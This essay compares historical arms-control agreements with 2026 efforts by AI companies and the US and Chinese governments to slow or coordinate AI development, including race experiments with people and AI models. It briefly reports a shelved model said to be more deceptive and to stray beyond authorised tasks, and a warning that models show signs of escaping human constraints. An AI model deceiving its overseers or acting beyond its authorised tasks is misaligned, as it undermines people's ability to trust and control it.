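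After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger and more expensive battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The limits were below existing levels, so most signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to the U.S. Navy.

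| Country | What it gave up | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 ships built, begun or planned, and new fortifications on Guam and in the Philippines | Equality with Britain, and a lead over Japan, at much lower cost |
| Britain | 23 ships, and its claim to the world's largest navy | Escape from a building race against a richer country |
| Japan | 17 ships, and its demand for 70 percent of American strength | A smaller American fleet, and limits on American bases nearby |

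The countries negotiating in Washington knew who was ahead and still reached a deal. Hughes could propose freezing roughly the existing balance of fleets, which gave them an obvious division of the kind missing from the earlier bargaining example once both sides knew who led. Japan wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, but American codebreakers read the instructions from Tokyo and learned that it would settle for six. Knowing this helped the United States get better terms and did not prevent an agreement.

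Cost also mattered. The US Congress was reluctant to pay for the planned fleet, and Britain was in debt after the war. Japan's moderates feared that an arms race would burden its economy, and Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Matthew Costlow, of the National Institute for Public Policy, concludes that arms control usually ratifies decisions states have already made. This is only partly true of the Washington treaty. Congress might well have cancelled some ships anyway, but the United States gave up a battleship already three-quarters complete.

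The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains, and the rivalry moved to those ships. Britain had asked the conference to abolish submarines, which had nearly starved it during the war, but France had refused. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes of such negotiations. When governments know their strengths, each has an incentive to propose limits on the weapons that favour its rivals.

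Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended for everyone two years later. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Japan and Germany. Japanese officers who had resented the ratio from the start had gained influence, which inspections could not have prevented. Even so, the battleship limits lasted nearly three times as long as the original balloon ban and required far greater sacrifices.

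They may have been easier to accept because the build-up had no endpoint for one country to reach first, and because the United States had the industrial capacity to outbuild any country that cheated.

### When inspectors would see too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why governments so rarely limit their weapons, when doing so would save everyone money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a government could let inspectors in. They argue that the access inspectors need to prove a country has no forbidden weapons can also show its enemies where to attack.

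In one model, a country may secretly build a weapon while another watches it. An agreement between them works only if the watcher is likely enough to detect cheating and the watched country doesn't become so exposed that the watcher would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

Suppose a secret programme costs a country 0.5 in each period. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 more to it than being caught, and having the weapon is worth 10 more than being caught. The programme succeeds with probability λ in each period, and if it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. A cheat that neither succeeds nor gets caught keeps the benefits of the agreement. Leaving out any discount for the future, cheating is worth

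10λ + 3(1 − λ)(1 − τ) − 0.5

The country keeps its word if this is no more than 3.

| Chance that the secret programme succeeds in one period | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 76% |

A weapon that takes years to build needs little monitoring, while one a country can produce quickly needs a great deal. Suppose that inspectors thorough enough to catch more than 60 percent of cheats would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile. An agreement could then cover the two slower weapons, but no level of inspection would work for the fastest. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

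Battleships took years to build, and shipyards could not hide them. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one, so the Washington treaty needed no inspectors.

Between the wars, the great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but failed to agree. Civilian factories could quickly switch to warplanes, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in defeated Germany. But Britain would not admit inspectors, because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

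Coe and Vaynman find a more extreme case in Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to organise a coup, and the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. To prove that the programmes had stopped, that office would have had to reveal how it kept him alive. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

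Better-designed inspections can help. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, after rejecting "anytime, anywhere" inspections as too revealing. American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Neutral inspectors could also help, but only if both sides trust them, which may be difficult because American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations teams in Iraq.

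Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks get their way because governments cannot accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. Their argument is plausible for armies between the wars, but it explains less about Japan's departure from the naval treaties, because detecting cheating was never the main difficulty there. The arms races they study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much governments would have saved if inspections had revealed less.

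### The Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to negotiate about the atomic bomb before it existed. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the wartime project, which Stalin already knew about from his spies, and to propose international control. They refused, and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

By 1946 the United States had a handful of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. That March a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Its members doubted that inspectors could police such plants if governments owned them. If the authority owned them all, any government that seized one would immediately alert the others.

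President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that put the steps in a different order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority takes control, with inspections and punishments in place | Governments ban the making and use of atomic bombs |
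| Next | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Later | The authority receives the remaining knowledge of how to produce atomic energy | Governments work out inspections and penalties |
| Veto over punishment | Abolished | Kept |

Each country's plan put the steps in an order that would have left the other exposed until the last step was done. Under the American plan, inspectors would have mapped Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had bombs to drop on them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

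Coe and Vaynman find that, from the start of the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments both worried about what inspections might reveal. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union had even more to fear from inspectors, because secrecy was one of its few protections against American bombers.

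Smaller steps might have reduced the danger. For example, the United States could have given up one bomb for each group of Soviet sites that inspectors visited. But neither side could take back what it had revealed, whether that was the location of a Soviet mine or what Soviet scientists had learned from the Americans.

Both governments knew the United States was ahead, but not for how long. Groves expected the American monopoly to last up to 20 years, while the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that a rival might need only three or four. An American who believed Groves had little reason to hurry a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had stolen American designs to work from, so he had little reason to accept a deal that would stop him. Both sides could think that time favoured them, which is a form of mutual optimism.

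Even so, known American superiority was probably not the only reason the talks failed. The two governments were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, and in August Congress made it a crime to share atomic secrets even with Britain. The Soviet Union did not want to lose its veto in a United Nations where it was usually outvoted. Above all, Stalin may have been determined to get a bomb whatever terms were offered.

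At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

### A ban without inspections

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers had told him that the weapons were unpredictable in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. American officials also worried that biological weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing. These were judgements about what the weapons were worth, and did not depend on ignorance about who would be best at making them.

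The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of a secret weapons programme eventually employing tens of thousands of people. After an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes,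 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

Scientists began combining genes from different organisms at about the time governments signed the treaty. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that these methods could produce much better weapons and that their country was falling behind. Biological weapons, like aircraft after 1899, began to look more valuable after governments had agreed to ban them. The balloon ban had an end date, so governments that changed their minds could let it expire, but the 1972 treaty had no end date. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn with three months' notice, but doing so would have revealed its intentions, so it stayed in the treaty and cheated.

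Distrust contributed too. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before moving to the United States, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating. He changed his mind when he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found that the work had stopped. He may have exaggerated his earlier belief to excuse what he had done. If he was sincere, earlier visits might have undermined one argument for the Soviet programme, though not Ovchinnikov's.

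Inspections would have been difficult, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that inspectors could expose the secrets of drug companies and the country's germ defences, and would probably still miss a determined cheat. If they were right, biological weapons belong in the bottom row of the table of detection rates, where any inspection strict enough to work would reveal too much for governments to accept.

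### How much four cases can prove

Only the balloon ban covered a weapon whose value almost nobody knew, and it is weak evidence that ignorance helps governments agree. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ignorance doubles the chance of an agreement, from 30 to 60 percent, or makes no difference. One agreement made in ignorance should raise their confidence that ignorance helps from 50 to 67 percent. But if governments would almost certainly have banned bombing from balloons anyway, because it was useless, the ban was about as likely whether or not ignorance helps, and it should hardly change their confidence.

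A few cases can still disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. The Washington treaty shows that rivals can agree when everyone knows who leads. The Soviet programme shows that a ban can fail even when one of the main parties has decided the weapon is not worth having. We can't infer from these two cases how often either outcome occurs, especially since historians write more about famous treaties and failures than about talks that never began.

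None of the four is an agreement that two sides made about a weapon they both expected to be decisive, while neither knew who would get it first. Bohr's proposal came closest, but by 1944 the Americans were far ahead of the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt and Churchill never put the proposal to Stalin.

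## How people, firms and governments behave in such races

Researchers have studied how people behave in races by running artificial ones, where they can set the level of danger and count careless choices. Since July 2026, AI companies and governments have also made public offers about slowing down or cooperating, and we can compare those offers with what they did next.

### A race for two pounds

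In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had each run an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. Each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, giving races an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level shared the prize.

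An unsafe step also earned a little more in the round itself. Against a safe opponent it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for a safe step, and against an unsafe opponent it earned 2 points, compared with 0.6. At the end of the race, the winner could lose everything, but the loser faced no such risk. The winner's chance of losing everything grew with their share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had taken unsafe steps half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

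If each player sticks to one kind of step for nine rounds, player A can expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | A unsafe, B safe | Both unsafe | A safe, B unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the game is a deadlock, because even two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 or 90 percent, it is a trust dilemma. But players can also mix safe and unsafe steps, which again makes it tempting to cheat. If B takes only safe steps, A can win the whole prize with a single unsafe step. Even at the highest risk level, this is worth about 99 points to A, compared with 59 for staying safe. If B copies the unsafe step, B catches up a round later, so A wins only if the race ends before then.

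The game was completed by 340 people. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe step 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their expectations that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, or that a player's general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would affect the choices.

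Even the difference between the 10 percent group and the others is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. When they adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would take an unsafe step were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just taken one. Players copied each other's safe steps as well as their unsafe ones, as we would expect from people in a trust dilemma.

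The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people careless, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Across all situations, a player's position had no clear effect on average. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

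The players could see each other's moves and progress, so the game does not show how people behave when they don't know who is ahead. It also has no shared disaster, since a careless winner ruined only itself.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with AI models, each playing against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table shows how often people and five of the models chose the unsafe step instead of the safe one.

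| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The last row comes from a model of a population in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. People were more careful than this model predicts when the danger was low or moderate, and far more careless when it was high.

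Pham and colleagues also tested two Claude models. Claude Opus 5 took unsafe steps almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. A player who raced in deadlock and cooperated in a trust dilemma would behave the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its opponent's last move, as people did.

A model's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. When Pham and colleagues described the imaginary company's boss as someone who loves risk rather than someone who avoids it, the share of unsafe steps rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for gambling was almost unrelated to their choices. AI agents that make safety decisions for companies may therefore be as careful or as reckless as the companies tell them to be.

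These results are weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Each model figure in the table comes from only ten races. Pham and colleagues tested whether one other small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore make sensible-looking choices without keeping track of who is winning.

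### Acting out a race between governments

Role-play can include spies, treaties and wars, which the simple game leaves out. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise, teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies as they compete to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

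The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in private, and they tended to side with their own country. Players constantly stole one another's models and methods, and several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. When one side was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system.

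Cooperation was hard in the games and usually came only when governments imposed it, for example by taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. Teams that had agreed to slow down still struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved some coordination between rivals.

The exercise also made the people who ran it more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. In the race models, such an agreement lowers enmity, although players in a game do not face the consequences if the winner breaks it.

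These findings are the recollections of three people who led the games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe events as common or rare without counting them. The games are meant partly to teach players about the dangers of AI, and their designers built a race into them. They are therefore better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how likely failure is.

### What the companies have offered

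In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have now signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The tools would have to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, as Fortune explains.

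Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge matters if the companies are in a trust dilemma, racing only because they are unsure of one another. But signing is easy, and someone who expected the plan to fail could sign too. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, according to a headline in The AI Daily Brief.

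Amodei went further in his essay of September 12. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
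- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets others check a later promise to slow down but does not itself slow anything. Both steps that would slow Anthropic down depend on other people, so the plan is consistent with a company that would stop if its rivals did, though a company that only wanted to look responsible might make the same offer.

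ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argued that such a limit would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". This assumes that decisiveness is fairly low. If a lead of a few weeks could settle the race, even a slightly uneven slowdown could be disastrous for one side.

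OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea of embedded evaluators "great" and promised that his company would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Elon Musk agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment that Google scientist Stephanie Chan added to *Pacing the Frontier*.

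The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, makes it harder to turn these statements into an agreement. Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade, and an article in Lawfare explains why a pause might violate it. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, and a deal to limit output can be one of them. A workable pause needs clear rules about when it starts and ends, and those rules would make it look more like a deal between competitors about when to sell their products.

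A company that would stop if its rivals did may therefore be unable to sign a contract saying so. But Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can still slow down by itself or ask Congress for a law that binds everyone. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption is correct for precautions OpenAI can take alone, but it does not solve the problem of a joint limit on speed.

Critics suspect that the companies want a slowdown because they would profit from it. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. His essay gives some grounds for this suspicion, because it says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A limit that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader, and all of them could save money on computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have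 also been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI has put this off until at least next year while it works on safety.

But some of the support comes from people who would not gain from preserving the companies' current ranking. Schulman works for a much smaller company, and Shengjia Zhao, who also signed, is chief scientist of Meta AI, which is behind the leaders. A slowdown that makes everyone safer can also benefit a leader. The suspicion is a good reason to examine the terms of a slowdown, especially whether a company that is behind could catch up under them, but not to reject every proposal.

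### What the companies have done

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, a company whose rivals are racing should race too. We therefore can't infer from the steady flow of new models whether a company would stop if the others did. We can find better evidence in what it gives up while its rivals keep going, and in whether it helps build a system for checking promises.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved it without waiting for a rival to do something similar. But it gave up fairly little, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November and a deceptive model might have lost customers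 anyway. OpenAI was more careful about what it released, but it did not promise to develop the next model more slowly.

Anthropic's decision on November 30 to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks is stronger evidence, because it affects development itself. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, a rival advancing at the pace METR has measured could increase the length of the tasks its models complete by about 30 percent. Anthropic will probably lose less ground than that, since it can keep improving its existing models. Like OpenAI, it did not make the delay conditional on what others did. Both companies behave as if more speed is not always better, but neither has accepted a delay long enough to seriously risk its place among the leaders.

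Both companies also gave outside evaluators access, though OpenAI's was narrower than many researchers expected after Altman's promise. A company that intended to race whatever its rivals did would have little reason to make cheating easier to detect, unless it valued the good publicity more. Compared with OpenAI's access, Anthropic's broader access therefore fits somewhat better with its claim that it would stop if others did.

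Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger flagship models in November. According to Artificial Analysis, Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, one of which briefly took first place. These releases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry is slowing down. But nobody has offered Google a limit that would also bind its competitors, so its releases do not prove that it would refuse one.

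The companies have behaved rather like the people in the experiment. They sometimes take a safe step without a guarantee, but they watch their rivals closely. They also resemble the companies in *Intelligence Rising*, which talked about safety more than they practised it. However, the shelved model and the delayed run show that real companies do not always put speed first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

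Trump and Xi agreed on a new AI dialogue when they met in Washington in September. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments chose a narrower subject. They promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

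Some people compared this channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

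Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, but said neither country should have illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

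Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed, for example, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

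This principle could prevent some accidents in a crisis, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation. Like the governments that banned bombing from balloons in 1899, the two countries have given up little that they currently want. They could still build on the agreement by sharing testing methods and using the incident channel. Each would then learn more about how the other judges danger, which both need to know before they can agree on warning signs.

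The US government also continued to compete, tightening restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. At the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

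Trump has behaved as if racing were best whatever China does, except where cooperation wouldn't slow America down. Bessent's statement that America cannot pause because China won't leaves more room for a deal, but he has not publicly offered to slow down if China does. The administration has already tolerated some delay. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. The government accepted that interruption to keep technology out of foreign hands, and it could presumably accept one for safety if it considered the danger serious enough.

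China's statements sound more cautious. After the September agreement, China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language he had seen on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

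If China's leaders believe the essay, they may see the race as a trust dilemma. But the party can publish a warning without accepting any limit on its own companies, and Xi had reportedly rejected a slowdown two months earlier. A country that is behind also has reason to make its rival more cautious. China's behaviour could fit either a government that would slow down if America did or one that would use an American slowdown to catch up.

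The incident channel could provide better evidence of each government's intentions. A government that reported a serious accident in one of its own laboratories would give its rival a reason to be careful, but might also reveal how advanced its technology was. A government that wanted only to win would probably stay silent, or report just enough to frighten its rival into slowing down.
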